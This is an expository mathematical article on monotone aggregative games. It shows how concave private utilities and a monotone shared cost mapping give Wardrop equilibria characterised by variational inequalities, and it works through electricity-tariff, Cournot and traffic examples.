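# Monotone games: concave utilities, monotone shared costs and the existence of equilibria

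## Players, private utilities and a shared cost

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends on their own action and on one summary of what everybody does, usually the sum or the average. Traffic is the standard example. A driver's journey time depends on the route and on how many other cars are on it, not on who is in them. Electricity is similar when the price in each hour depends on total demand, and so is a market where several firms sell one product at one price. Monotone games are an especially well-behaved kind of aggregative game. Roughly, each player has diminishing returns to their own action, and the shared cost goes up with use.

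In *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952), the traffic engineer Wardrop described how drivers would spread themselves over alternative routes. Rosen's *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games* (1965) defined games with concave payoffs and studied when they have exactly one equilibrium. Jacquot and Wan's *Nonatomic Aggregative Games with Infinitely Many Types* (2019) combined these two lines of work for very large populations in which every player may have different options and tastes. The final version appeared in the *European Journal of Operational Research* in 2022.

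### Actions, profiles and the aggregate

A player chooses an action x, which is a list of T numbers, such as the flow to send down each of T roads, the output of each of T goods, or the electricity to use in each of T periods. The lists open to a player form the player's action set, which is assumed to be closed, bounded and convex. Convex means that any weighted average of two allowed actions is also allowed. A household that divides its electricity between day and night has a convex action set. A commuter who must take one road or the other does not, so traffic models often let each player divide a flow of vehicles, as a haulier with many lorries can.

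A profile lists one action for every player, and the aggregate X is the sum or average of those actions, computed separately for each road or hour. With infinitely many players, the sum becomes an integral. Jacquot and Wan label the players by the points θ of the interval from 0 to 1 and set X_t = ∫ x_{θ,t} dθ. A single point has length zero, so a change in one player's action does not change X. Such a game is called a continuum, or nonatomic, game. The profile must be a measurable function of θ for the integral to be defined. Jacquot and Wan point out that this requirement ties the players' choices together slightly, which has no counterpart in a finite game.

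### Why concavity helps

Cost is minus payoff, so a player who maximizes payoff minimizes cost. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points of its graph never rises above the graph, and convex if the line never dips below it. A concave payoff therefore gives a convex cost, and papers on this subject often switch between the two.

The slope of a concave payoff in one variable never increases from left to right, so once the payoff stops rising, it cannot rise again. For example, a firm that sells at a price of 4 per unit and pays x²/2 to produce x units has payoff 4x − x²/2. The slope is 4 − x, which is zero at x = 4. The tangent line at that point is horizontal, at height 8, and the whole graph lies on or below it. The slope at this single point is therefore enough to show that no other output earns more than 8. If the payoff were not concave, a zero slope might mark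 only a local maximum or even a local minimum, and the firm would have to check the payoff at all other outputs.

The same argument works in any number of dimensions. A convex cost f lies above its tangent planes, f(y) ≥ f(x) + ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩, where ∇f is the gradient (the list of slopes) and ⟨a, b⟩ multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. If the gradient is zero at x, then f(y) ≥ f(x) for every y. Davenport (2021) notes that most algorithms for minimizing convex functions without constraints rely on this fact, and that a convex function may have no minimum at all. A continuous cost does have a minimum on a closed and bounded action set, but the minimum may be at the edge, where the slope need not be zero. If the firm above has capacity for only 3 units, it produces 3, where the slope is 1 and points out of the action set.

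### The cost ⟨x, c(X)⟩ − u(x)

Jacquot and Wan single out games in which player θ has the cost

f_θ(x_θ, X) = ⟨x_θ, c(X)⟩ − u_θ(x_θ).

The aggregate cost mapping c takes the aggregate X and returns a cost per unit for each of the T roads, goods or periods, the same for every player. The product ⟨x_θ, c(X)⟩ is the player's total cost, which is quantity times unit cost, summed over the T entries. The private utility u_θ depends only on the player's own action and may differ from player to player, so players affect one another only through c. *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (Paccagnan, Gentile et al., 2017) uses the same form for a finite population, with X as the average, and applies it to electric vehicle charging and route choice.

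Jacquot and Wan give three readings of the formula. In the simplest versions c_t depends only on its own total X_t:

| Setting | Action x_t | c_t(X_t) | u(x) | c_t is nondecreasing when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road congestion | flow on road t | cost per unit of flow | benefit of the chosen routes | extra traffic never makes the road faster |
| Cournot competition | output of good t | minus the market price | minus the cost of production | extra supply never raises the price |
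| Public good | contribution to good t | minus the benefit per unit | minus the cost of contributing | a larger total never raises the benefit per unit |

In Cournot competition, where firms choose quantities and the market sets the price, the shared cost c is usually negative because selling brings money in. If the price is 12 − X, then c(X) = X − 12, which is negative at any positive price but still increases with X. Monotonicity depends on whether c increases, not on its sign. The private utility u is the negative of the production cost, so u is concave exactly when that cost is convex.

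In this formula, a player's benefit from the public good is proportional to the player's own contribution, whereas in the textbook public-goods game everyone enjoys the total whether they contributed or not. Also, c is nondecreasing only if the benefit per unit stays level or falls as the total grows. That is plausible for a shared facility that gets crowded, but it fails for goods such as a messaging network, which is worth more to each user the more people use it.

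### Nash and Wardrop equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which no player can lower their cost by changing only their own action. With finitely many players, such a change also changes the aggregate X, and the Nash definition includes this effect. In a Wardrop equilibrium, each player's action is best when X is held fixed. Paccagnan and colleagues define both for the same finite game, and the definitions differ only in whether the player's new action also enters the average.

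Two firms face the price 12 − X, and each has production costs x²/2. In a Wardrop equilibrium, each firm treats the price as given and produces until its marginal cost, x, equals that price, so each produces 4 units at a price of 4. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because if one firm alone cuts its output to 8/3, the price rises and that firm's profit increases from 8 to about 10.7. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm produces 3 units, the price is 6, and each earns 13.5. Economists would call the Wardrop outcome perfect competition, because the firms act as price-takers even though there are only two.

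The gap comes from the term x c′(X) in the marginal cost, which a Wardrop player leaves out. *Monotonicity, Uniqueness and Frank-Wolfe Dynamics in Atomic Splittable Congestion Games* (Harks, 2026) studies finitely many players who divide their demand over shared resources, each with cost ⟨x, c(X)⟩ and no private utility. A player's marginal cost of using a resource is then c(X) + x c′(X), where c(X) is the current unit cost and x c′(X) is the amount the player's extra use adds to the cost of the units they already had.

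As the population grows, each player's share of the aggregate shrinks and so does this term. With 100 firms in the same market, Nash output per firm is 12/102 and Wardrop output is 12/101, a difference of about one per cent. In a continuum game each player's own effect is exactly zero, so the Nash condition reduces to the Wardrop condition. It has to hold only for almost every player, since a set of players of total length zero cannot affect the aggregate. Another reason to use the Wardrop version is its lower computational complexity. *Distributed Algorithm for Robust Wardrop Equilibrium in Uncertain Aggregative Congestion Games* (2026) attributes this to players not having to account for the coupled effects of the others' strategies when they consider a change.

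Wardrop stated the idea for roads as the condition that all routes in use take the same time and a single vehicle on any unused route would take longer. In his model the journey time on a route is b/(1 − q/p), where q is the added flow, b the time before any is added, and p the added flow at which the time becomes infinite, so journey time rises with flow. If one used route were faster than another, drivers would move to it until the times were equal. Wardrop also considered a rival criterion, the distribution that minimises the average journey time. The two do not generally agree, so an equilibrium, a profile that nobody wants to leave, is not necessarily the best one for the group.

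### What "monotone" means for a mapping

For a function of one variable, monotone here means nondecreasing. An equivalent way to write this is (c(X) − c(Y))(X − Y) ≥ 0 for all X and Y: whenever the total goes up, the unit cost does not go down. The advantage of this clumsier version is that it carries over to lists. A mapping c is monotone if

⟨c(X) − c(Y), X − Y⟩ ≥ 0 for all X and Y.

The unit cost function c is monotone if, for any two aggregates X and Y, the sum of the change in each unit cost from Y to X times the change in the corresponding total is never negative. This holds when each c_t depends only on its own X_t and is nondecreasing, because every product in the sum is then at least zero.

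When the roads or periods affect one another, "monotone" no longer means "increasing" in the everyday sense. Suppose there are two roads and c(X) = (X₂, X₁), so that traffic on each road slows down only the other one. No unit cost falls when a total rises, but the mapping is not monotone. If one unit of traffic moves from road 2 to road 1, the totals change by (1, −1) and the unit costs by (−1, 1), so the sum of the products is −2. The sum is negative because the road that gained traffic became cheaper and the one that lost traffic became more expensive. Conversely, the mapping c(X) = (X₂, −X₁) is monotone because the sum is always zero, although the second unit cost falls as X₁ rises.

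Most applications fall between these extremes. Let c(X) = (X₁ + kX₂, kX₁ + X₂), where k measures how strongly each road affects the other. For changes d₁ and d₂ in the totals, the sum is d₁² + 2k d₁d₂ + d₂², which is never negative exactly when −1 ≤ k ≤ 1. A road's traffic must therefore affect its own cost at least as strongly as it affects the other road's. Paccagnan and colleagues use a general test for differentiable mappings. A mapping is monotone on an open convex set exactly when the average of its matrix of partial derivatives and that matrix's transpose has no negative eigenvalue at any point. In the two-road example, the eigenvalues are 1 + k and 1 − k.

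### An example with electricity

Jacquot and Wan motivate their model with a problem from the French power system. An energy operator wants to know how some 30 million households would respond to a tariff with peak and off-peak prices. Each household has some flexible energy, say for heating water or charging a car, that it can use in either period. The operator cannot learn this amount for every household, for practical and privacy reasons, but it may well know the distribution. In the example the distribution is uniform between 0 and 20 kWh, with a mean of 10 kWh. The continuum model needs only this distribution. It places the households along the interval from 0 to 1 in increasing order of flexible energy, so household θ has 20θ kWh.

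Household θ chooses x_O kWh off-peak and x_P kWh at peak, neither of them negative, with x_O + x_P = 20θ. Let X_O and X_P be the averages over all households, so that X_O + X_P = 10. Jacquot and Wan make each unit cost proportional to average use in its period, with a steeper rise at peak. With the numbers 1 and 3 for the two rates, the household pays

x_O · X_O + x_P · 3X_P.

There is no private utility, so u = 0, which is concave because it is constant. The aggregate cost mapping is c(X) = (X_O, 3X_P). Each unit cost rises with its own average, so c is monotone. All households have the same cost function and differ only in how much energy they have to place, which gives each a different action set.

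Suppose every household splits its energy evenly. Both averages are 5, and the unit costs are 5 off-peak and 15 at peak. A household with 20 kWh pays 200, but would pay 100 if it alone moved everything off-peak. Every other household could halve its cost in the same way. But if they all move, the off-peak unit cost rises to 10 and the peak unit cost drops to zero, so every household would prefer to move its energy to peak. If there is an equilibrium, it lies between these two profiles.

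Do a concave u and a monotone c guarantee that an equilibrium exists, here and in every other game with this form of cost? Do they also make the equilibrium unique, or give a way to compute one? Existence does not always require concavity. In a continuum game with no limit on the aggregate, Jacquot and Wan use an older theorem of Rath's to obtain a Wardrop equilibrium from continuous costs without any concavity. Harks shows that when finitely many players take their own effect on the cost into account, nondecreasing unit costs do not always make the game monotone.

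## Writing an equilibrium as a variational inequality

An equilibrium must satisfy one condition per player, and each condition depends on what all the other players do. With 30 million households, there are 30 million conditions. When the costs are convex, these conditions together are equivalent to a single inequality. Proofs that an equilibrium exists or is unique often start from this inequality, as do many algorithms for computing one.

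### One player's best action

Suppose a player has a differentiable convex cost f and a convex action set. An action x* minimizes f exactly when

⟨∇f(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every action x in the set.

The difference x − x* is the move from x* to x, and the product is the rate at which the cost initially changes along that move. The condition therefore means that no allowed move initially lowers the cost.

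Let x* be a best action and x any other action. Since the set is convex, the player can move any fraction t of the way from x* to x. The cost f along the way is never below f(x*), so its slope at t = 0, which is ⟨∇f(x*), x − x*⟩, cannot be negative. Conversely, suppose this product is nonnegative for every x. A convex cost lies on or above its tangent planes, so f(x) ≥ f(x*) + ⟨∇f(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ f(x*) for every x, and x* is a best action.

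The inequality also covers actions at the edge of the set. The firm with capacity for 3 units has cost x²/2 − 4x, with slope −1 at x = 3. The firm can only decrease x from there, so x − 3 is zero or negative, and −1 · (x − 3) is zero or positive.

### Adding up the players

Now take finitely many players. Let K be the set of all profiles, and let F(x) be the stacked gradient, which lists the gradient of each player's cost in that player's own action. At a Nash equilibrium x*, every player's inequality holds. Adding them gives

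⟨F(x*), x − x*⟩ ≥ 0 for every profile x in K.

The problem of finding such an x* is called a variational inequality. We recover the separate conditions by choosing a profile x that differs from x* only in player i's action. The other players' terms are then zero, which leaves player i's own inequality. By convexity, this inequality implies that x*_i is a best action. Sakos (2025) writes out this proof line by line in *Foundations of Variational Inequalities* and credits the theorem to Bensoussan (1974).

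In the two-firm market with price 12 − X and production costs x²/2, firm 1 has the cost x₁(x₁ + x₂ − 12) + x₁²/2. Its slope in x₁ is 3x₁ + x₂ − 12, and firm 2's slope is 3x₂ + x₁ − 12. Both are zero at (3, 3), the Nash equilibrium, so the left side of the variational inequality is zero for every profile. For price-taking firms the slopes are 2x₁ + x₂ − 12 and 2x₂ + x₁ − 12, which are both zero at (4, 4), the Wardrop equilibrium. Nash and Wardrop equilibria of the same game therefore solve variational inequalities of the same form, but with different mappings F.

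If firm 1 could produce at most 2 units, the Nash equilibrium would be (2, 10/3), where F = (−8/3, 0). Firm 1 would like to produce more but cannot. The left side of the variational inequality is −8/3 · (x₁ − 2), which is never negative when x₁ ≤ 2.

The product in the variational inequality counts the effect of each player's move on that player's own cost and leaves out the effect on everybody else. Jacquot and Wan (2018), in *Nonsmooth Aggregative Games with Coupling Constraints and Infinitely Many Classes of Players*, write that any joint move raises the players' total costs, which is true only in this narrow sense. If both firms cut their output from 3 to 2.4, each earns 14.4 instead of 13.5, so the joint move lowers the total cost even though the variational inequality holds at (3, 3).

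### Where convexity matters

Sakos points out that when the action sets are convex and the costs are differentiable, every Nash equilibrium solves the variational inequality, even if the costs are not convex. The proof needs convex costs only for the converse, that every solution is an equilibrium.

Suppose the unit cost is always 1, each player chooses x between 0 and 1, and the private utility is x², which is convex instead of concave. A player's cost is then x − x², with slope 1 − 2x. The slope is zero at x = 1/2, so the profile in which everyone plays 1/2 solves the variational inequality. But this profile is not an equilibrium, because a player's cost is highest at x = 1/2, where it is 1/4, and falls to 0 at x = 0 and x = 1.

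A solution of the variational inequality in a game without convex costs is called a quasi-Nash equilibrium. *Existence of Solutions for Non-monotone Variational Inequalities and Implications for Games* (Arefizadeh and Nedić, 2025) motivates the concept with players of bounded rationality, who cannot search their whole action set and settle for an action that looks better than its neighbours. The example shows that the definition is weaker than this motivation suggests, because 1/2 satisfies the condition on the slope but is worse than all its neighbours. Distinguishing such a point from a local minimum generally requires second derivatives as well.

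In *Equilibrium Invariance, Proximality, and Surrogation*, Xiao and Shanbhag (2026) define a quasi-Nash equilibrium for costs with kinks as a point where no player's cost has a negative directional derivative in any allowed direction. When the costs are smooth, these points are exactly the solutions of the variational inequality. When the costs are convex, kinks do not require a concept weaker than Nash equilibrium. Jacquot and Wan replace the gradient at a kink with the set of slopes of all lines or planes that touch the graph there from below, and require the inequality to hold for at least one of these slopes. This case matters in practice because tariffs often change rate at a threshold, which creates a kink in the cost.

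The proof also does not need full convexity. In *Learning in Games with Continuous Action Sets and Unknown Payoff Functions* (Mertikopoulos and Zhou, 2016), the equivalence holds for pseudo-concave payoffs, which correspond to pseudo-convex costs. A cost is pseudo-convex if a move whose product with the gradient is nonnegative never lowers the cost. For example, x + x³ on the interval from −1 to 1 is not convex, but its slope is positive everywhere. The only solution of the variational inequality is x = −1, which is the action with the lowest cost. Arefizadeh and Nedić give another condition under which a quasi-Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, a Polyak–Łojasiewicz type condition, which roughly means that a cost can be flat only where it is lowest.

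In the model with cost ⟨x, c(X)⟩ − u(x), a concave u is enough to make the cost convex in x for Wardrop equilibria, because X is fixed and ⟨x, c(X)⟩ is therefore linear in x. The function c does not have to be monotone. For Nash equilibria with finitely many players, c(X) also depends on the player's own x, and an increasing c is not always enough. For example, if c(X) = 1 − e^(−X), then x c(X) is concave in x once x exceeds 2.

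### Infinitely many players

In a continuum game, the sum over players becomes an integral. Player θ's gradient is taken in the player's own action with X held fixed, which gives c(X) − ∇u_θ(x_θ). Jacquot and Wan prove an equivalence for general convex costs that, for this form of cost, reads as follows. A profile x* with aggregate X* is a Wardrop equilibrium exactly when

∫ ⟨c(X*) − ∇u_θ(x*_θ), x_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0 for every profile x.

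Integrating the players' conditions over θ gives the integral form, provided the gradients are a measurable function of θ. Jacquot and Wan prove measurability by writing each gradient as a limit of difference quotients. These are measurable by assumption, and a limit of measurable functions is measurable.

The way back is harder. With finitely many players, it was enough to change one player's action at a time. Here a single player has length zero, so changing one action leaves the integral exactly as it was. Jacquot and Wan argue by contradiction with a whole group instead. Suppose x* satisfies the integral inequality but is not a Wardrop equilibrium. Then there is a group of players of positive length who could all lower their costs at the current aggregate X*. Let each member θ of the group switch to a cheapest action y_θ, and leave everyone else at x*. By convexity, the product for each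 member is at most the change in that member's cost,

⟨∇f_θ(x*_θ, X*), y_θ − x*_θ⟩ ≤ f_θ(y_θ, X*) − f_θ(x*_θ, X*) < 0,

where ∇ again means the gradient in the player's own action. For everyone else the product is zero. The integral is therefore negative, which contradicts the inequality.

This argument has a gap that does not arise with finitely many players. Some members of the group may have several actions that minimize their cost, and the proof must pick one for each member so that the new profile is still a measurable function of θ. The measurable maximum theorem, a standard result, guarantees that such a choice exists.

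In the variational inequality, X stays at X* even when a whole group moves, because the inequality only uses gradients at the profile x*. It compares x* with other profiles without evaluating the costs at their aggregates.

Rath's theorem gives Wardrop equilibria even when the costs are not convex. As before, these equilibria solve the variational inequality if the costs are differentiable and the action sets are convex, but the inequality may also have solutions that are not equilibria.

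### The electricity example solved

In the electricity example, the unit costs are X_O off-peak and 3X_P at peak, with X_O + X_P = 10. If one period were cheaper, every household would use all its energy in that period, making it the more expensive one. The two unit costs must therefore be equal, so X_O = 3X_P. This gives averages of 7.5 kWh off-peak and 2.5 kWh at peak, with a unit cost of 7.5 in both periods.

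To check this with the variational inequality, note that there is no private utility and every household faces the same unit costs. The integral reduces to ⟨c(X*), X − X*⟩, which depends only on the averages. For any other profile, with averages X_O and X_P,

7.5(X_O − 7.5) + 7.5(X_P − 2.5) = 7.5(X_O + X_P − 10) = 0.

The inequality holds with equality against every profile. The even split, with averages (5, 5) and unit costs 5 and 15, violates the inequality because, against the profile with everything off-peak, the left side is 5(10 − 5) + 15(0 − 5) = −50.

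The household with 20 kWh pays 150 in equilibrium, compared with 200 under the even split. The equilibrium averages are unique, but the households' individual actions are not. For example, every household could use three quarters of its energy off-peak, or households with less than 10 kWh could use all of theirs at peak while the others use all of theirs off-peak. Both give the same averages.

### A shared limit on the aggregate

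If the grid can carry an average of only 2 kWh per household at peak, the profile above, with 2.5, is no longer possible. Jacquot and Wan allow any limit of the form "X must lie in A", where A is a closed, bounded and convex set and at least one profile meets the limit. Examples are a capacity for each period or a bound on how much total use may change from one period to the next.

For finitely many players, a well-established way to include such a limit is to let each player choose any action that keeps the aggregate within the limit, given what the others are doing. A profile is a generalized Nash equilibrium if no player can do better by switching to another such action. The concept goes back to Debreu (1952), and Arrow and Debreu used it in 1954 for their theory of economic equilibrium. In *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, Facchinei and Kanzow (2007) report an objection by the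 economist Ichiishi, who called the result a "pseudo-game" because players must know what the others have chosen to know their own options, and the others are in the same position. Facchinei and Kanzow find this too narrow because, in some engineering applications, nobody actually plays the game. A designer computes the equilibrium because its properties are desirable, and then implements it.

The definition no longer works with infinitely many players, because one household has no effect on average peak use. Whether the cap is met depends only on the other households, so the cap either allows every choice the household could make or rules them all out.

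If we kept the definition and let a household make any move that leaves the average within the cap, no profile would be an equilibrium. Under the cap, peak use is at most 2 and off-peak use at least 8, so the unit cost is at most 6 at peak and at least 8 off-peak. Every household that uses energy off-peak would therefore gain by moving that use to peak. Each could do so alone without affecting the average, but together they would break the cap.

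Jacquot and Wan therefore define equilibrium by the variational inequality. A profile x* is a variational Wardrop equilibrium if it respects the limit and the integral inequality holds for every profile x that also respects the limit. The limit applies to the population's move as a whole, not to each household's separately.

In the example, the cap is reached, so the averages are (8, 2) and the unit costs are 8 and 6. For any other profile within the cap, X_O = 10 − X_P, and the left side of the inequality is

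8(X_O − 8) + 6(X_P − 2) = 8(2 − X_P) + 6(X_P − 2) = 2(2 − X_P).

This is zero or positive exactly because X_P ≤ 2. Without the cap, a profile with X_P = 2.5 would make it −1.

### The limit as an extra price

The factor 2 in the last formula is the gap between the two unit costs. If the operator added a charge of 2 per kWh to the peak price, households would pay 8 in both periods and none would want to switch periods. The capped profile is then an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium of the game with no cap and a peak price raised by 2 per kWh.

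This works in general. Suppose that a profile x* respects the cap, and that every household's action is best when peak electricity costs an extra μ ≥ 0 per kWh. Suppose also that μ is zero unless the cap is reached. Adding up the households' conditions gives, for every profile x,

∫ ⟨c(X*), x_θ − x*_θ⟩ dθ + μ(X_P − X*_P) ≥ 0.

If x also respects the cap, the term with μ is zero or negative, so the integral must be zero or positive, and x* is a variational equilibrium. For finitely many players and linear limits, Belgioioso and Grammatico (2018), in *Projected-gradient algorithms for Generalized Equilibrium seeking in Aggregative Games*, also use the converse. Once x* is known, F(x*) is fixed, so a variational equilibrium minimizes the linear function ⟨F(x*), x⟩ over all profiles x that respect the limits. The standard theory of constrained minimization then gives a multiplier, or shadow price,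 for each limit. They also assume a technical condition on the limits, which holds, for instance, if some profile satisfies every limit with strict inequality.

In the electricity example, a cap of k kWh leads to unit costs of 10 − k and 3k, so the extra price is their difference, 10 − 4k, as long as k is at most 2.5. It is 6 for a cap of 1 kWh and falls to zero at 2.5, where the cap no longer changes anything. For a limit on how much total use may rise from one hour to the next, the extra price is a charge in the later hour and an equal discount in the earlier one.

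If nobody charges the extra price, the variational equilibrium is hard to defend as a prediction. Households that use electricity off-peak pay 8 while they see others paying 6, and nothing stops any one of them from switching. Jacquot and Wan concede in their 2018 paper that the concept "can be problematic" for this reason. They defend it on the grounds that, under a stronger form of monotonicity, it is the limit of variational equilibria in games with finitely many players as the number of players grows, and in those games no single player can gain by an allowed move. This justifies the concept mathematically, but an actual operator would still need the extra charge or some way to ration peak electricity.

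### Generalized equilibria that are not variational

With finitely many players, both concepts make sense. Every variational equilibrium is a generalized Nash equilibrium, but some generalized Nash equilibria do not solve the variational inequality. To prove the first claim, we change one player's action, as in the case without a limit, while keeping the aggregate within the limit, and read off that player's inequality.

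Facchinei and Kanzow give an example with two players. Player 1 chooses x₁ and has the cost (x₁ − 1)², player 2 chooses x₂ and has the cost (x₂ − 1/2)², and their choices must satisfy x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. Player 1 prefers x₁ = 1 and player 2 prefers x₂ = 1/2, but the sum of these exceeds the limit. Every profile (α, 1 − α) with α between 1/2 and 1 is a generalized equilibrium, because both players are at or below their preferred amounts and neither can increase without breaking the limit.

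At the profile (1, 0), where player 1 has everything, the stacked gradient is (2(x₁ − 1), 2(x₂ − 1/2)) = (0, −1). The move from there to (1/2, 1/2), which also respects the limit, is (−1/2, 1/2). Its product with the gradient is −1/2, which is negative, so the variational inequality fails. The profile is still a generalized equilibrium, because player 2 can increase x₂ only if player 1 first reduces x₁, and player 1 has no reason to do so. The earlier proof fails here because adding up the players' conditions covers only combinations of moves that each player could make alone, and a shared limit also allows moves in which one player decreases so that another can increase.

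A generalized equilibrium lets players have different shadow prices for the same limit. At (α, 1 − α), player 1's shadow price is 2(1 − α) and player 2's is 2α − 1. They are equal only at α = 3/4, where both are 1/2. The stacked gradient at (3/4, 1/4) is (−1/2, −1/2), so the left side of the variational inequality is −(x₁ + x₂ − 1)/2, which is nonnegative whenever x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. This point is the only variational equilibrium among infinitely many generalized ones. *Stability of Lagrangian Generalized Nash Equilibriums* calls a common multiplier "a powerful equilibrium selection mechanism".

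Something similar happens with two households instead of a continuum. Suppose each has 10 kWh and the cap on the average is still 2, so together they can use 4 kWh at peak. Each household now takes into account its own effect on the unit costs. When the cap is reached, shifting a little more to peak changes a household's cost at the rate 2p − 7, where p is its current peak use. A household using less than 3.5 kWh at peak can therefore lower its cost by shifting more. Every division of the 4 kWh from (0.5, 3.5) to (3.5, 0.5) is a generalized equilibrium, so a household that claimed most of the capacity early could keep it. Only the equal division is a variational equilibrium.

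According to *A Shared-Constraint Approach to Multi-leader Multi-follower Games* (2012), a game with a generalized equilibrium also has a variational one under general conditions, but Belgioioso and Grammatico note that there are exceptions.

Researchers often choose the variational equilibrium because a common price seems fair, but Hall, Dörfler and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Limits of “Fairness” of the Variational Generalized Nash Equilibrium* that it is fair only if the players' costs are in comparable units. In the two-player example, suppose we multiply player 2's cost by 3, as if it were now in a different currency. Player 2's preferences and the generalized equilibria stay the same, but player 2's shadow price triples to 3(2α − 1), so the two shadow prices are now equal at α = 5/8. The variational equilibrium moves from (3/4, 1/4) to (5/8, 3/8), which favours player 2, whose cost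 now has the larger numbers. This is a minor worry for electricity bills in euros, at least if a euro matters equally to every household. It is more serious when the costs include discomfort or lost time, which have no obvious common unit.

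## How concave utilities and a monotone cost mapping make a game monotone

A variational inequality is easier to solve when its mapping is monotone, so it helps to know which games have a monotone stacked gradient. In a continuum game, the condition is that for any two profiles x and y,

∫ ⟨g_x(θ) − g_y(θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩ dθ ≥ 0,

where g_x(θ) is the gradient of player θ's cost in the player's own action at the profile x. Roughly, when the population moves from y to x, marginal costs go up, on balance, for whatever people now do more of. Jacquot and Wan call a game with this property monotone. They prove that a game with costs ⟨x_θ, c(X)⟩ − u_θ(x_θ) is monotone whenever c is a monotone mapping and every u_θ is concave.

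### The proof

Let X and Y be the aggregates of x and y. As before, player θ's gradient at x is c(X) − ∇u_θ(x_θ). The difference between the gradients at x and y is therefore

[c(X) − c(Y)] − [∇u_θ(x_θ) − ∇u_θ(y_θ)].

The bracket with c is the same list of numbers for every player, so we can take it out of the integral:

∫ ⟨c(X) − c(Y), x_θ − y_θ⟩ dθ = ⟨c(X) − c(Y), ∫ (x_θ − y_θ) dθ⟩ = ⟨c(X) − c(Y), X − Y⟩.

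This is zero or positive because c is monotone.

For the bracket with u_θ, recall that a concave function lies on or below its tangent planes. Using the tangent plane at x_θ and then the one at y_θ gives

u_θ(y_θ) ≤ u_θ(x_θ) + ⟨∇u_θ(x_θ), y_θ − x_θ⟩,

u_θ(x_θ) ≤ u_θ(y_θ) + ⟨∇u_θ(y_θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩.

When we add these two lines, the utilities cancel, and what remains is

⟨∇u_θ(x_θ) − ∇u_θ(y_θ), x_θ − y_θ⟩ ≤ 0.

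This holds for each player, so it holds for the integral. The whole expression is a nonnegative number minus a nonpositive number, which proves the result.

Concavity gives each player's term the right sign, while monotonicity of c guarantees the sign only for the population as a whole. In the electricity example, suppose average peak use falls and the peak price falls with it. A household that moves some energy to peak at the same time has a negative term in the integral, because its peak use rises while the price falls. The positive terms from households that moved energy away from peak outweigh it.

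The proof depends on everyone facing the same c. Suppose the unit cost of a road is X for half the drivers and 5X for the other half, whose vehicles are more affected by congestion. Both costs increase with X. Let each driver in the first half add 3 units of flow and each driver in the second half drop 1 unit, so that the average X rises by 1. The first half contributes ½ · 1 · 3 = 1.5 to the integral and the second half ½ · 5 · (−1) = −2.5. The total is −1, so this game is not monotone. Giving the players different weights, as Rosen did, can sometimes restore the inequality.

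The argument carries over to finitely many players who take the aggregate as given, with a sum in place of the integral. Paccagnan and colleagues prove this version for convex private costs and a monotone price. For Nash players, the gradient has an extra term that the proof does not cover.

### Testing the cost mapping

When roads or periods affect one another, nondecreasing unit costs are not enough to make c monotone, so the eigenvalue test mentioned earlier is needed. The test uses the matrix J of partial derivatives of c, whose entry in row s and column t is the rate at which c_s changes with X_t.

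To see why the test works, let d = X − Y and go from Y to X in a straight line. The change in c is the integral of its rate of change along the way, so

⟨c(X) − c(Y), d⟩ = ∫₀¹ ⟨J(Y + td) d, d⟩ dt.

If ⟨Jd, d⟩ is never negative, neither is the integral, and c is monotone. Conversely, if ⟨Jd, d⟩ is negative at some aggregate and the population can move in the direction d, then a short enough move in that direction violates monotonicity. Replacing J by its symmetric part, (J + Jᵀ)/2, where Jᵀ is J with rows and columns exchanged, does not change ⟨Jd, d⟩. So ⟨Jd, d⟩ is nonnegative for every d exactly when the symmetric part has no negative eigenvalue.

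Consider two roads that cross, where traffic on road 2 has priority and holds up the traffic on road 1. Let the unit costs be c₁ = X₁ + 3X₂ and c₂ = X₂, so that

J = [[1, 3], [0, 1]], with symmetric part [[1, 1.5], [1.5, 1]].

No entry of J is negative, so extra traffic never makes either road faster. But c is not monotone, because the symmetric part of J has eigenvalues 2.5 and −0.5, and one of these is negative. The eigenvalues of J itself are both 1, so checking them instead would wrongly suggest that c is monotone.

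The eigenvalue −0.5 belongs to the direction (1, −1), in which traffic moves from road 2 to road 1. If one unit moves, c₁ changes by 1 − 3 = −2 and c₂ by −1. Both roads get faster, but road 1, which gained traffic, speeds up more. Multiplying each road's change in cost by its change in traffic and adding the results gives −2 · 1 + (−1) · (−1) = −1.

In *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009) describe the monotone case as one of "self-defeating externalities". When some people switch from one option to another, the option they choose improves no more than the one they leave. At this junction the opposite happens, so each driver who switches to road 1 makes it more attractive for others to follow.

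As a result, the game can have several separate equilibria. Suppose road 2 is also longer, which adds a constant 15 to its unit cost and leaves J unchanged, and suppose each player has 10 units of flow to divide between the roads. Since X₂ = 10 − X₁, the difference c₁ − c₂ is 5 − X₁. If everyone uses road 1, the unit costs on roads 1 and 2 are 10 and 15, so nobody wants to switch. The same is true if everyone uses road 2, when the unit costs are 30 and 25. There is also an equilibrium with an average of 5 on each road, where both unit costs are 20. No other averages are in equilibrium. This cannot happen in a monotone game, where any mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium.

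If the effect of road 2 on road 1 is k instead of 3, the eigenvalues of the symmetric part are 1 + k/2 and 1 − k/2, so c is monotone as long as k is between −2 and 2. When the two roads affected each other equally, the limit was 1. The limit is twice as large here because the symmetric part averages the two cross-effects, and one of them is zero.

Hofbauer and Sandholm give a check for games with many roads that does not require eigenvalues. In terms of costs, it compares the effect of a road's traffic on its own cost with the road's cross effects, which are the effects of its traffic on other roads' costs and of their traffic on its cost. The mapping c is monotone if, for every road, the own effect is nonnegative and at least half the sum of the absolute values of the cross effects. Road 1 at the junction fails this check because its own effect is 1, while the sum is 3 and half of it is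 1.5. The check can fail even when c is monotone. For example, road 1 also fails it if c(X) = (X₁ + 2X₂, 2X₁ + 4X₂), but this c is monotone because the sum of the products is (d₁ + 2d₂)², which is never negative.

### Only possible changes count

The proof compares only aggregates that the population can reach. Jacquot and Wan assume that c is monotone on a box containing all the actions. This condition is simple to state but often stronger than necessary. In the electricity example, average peak and off-peak use always add up to 10 kWh, so any increase off-peak comes with an equal decrease at peak. It would not matter if both unit costs fell as total use rose, because total use cannot change.

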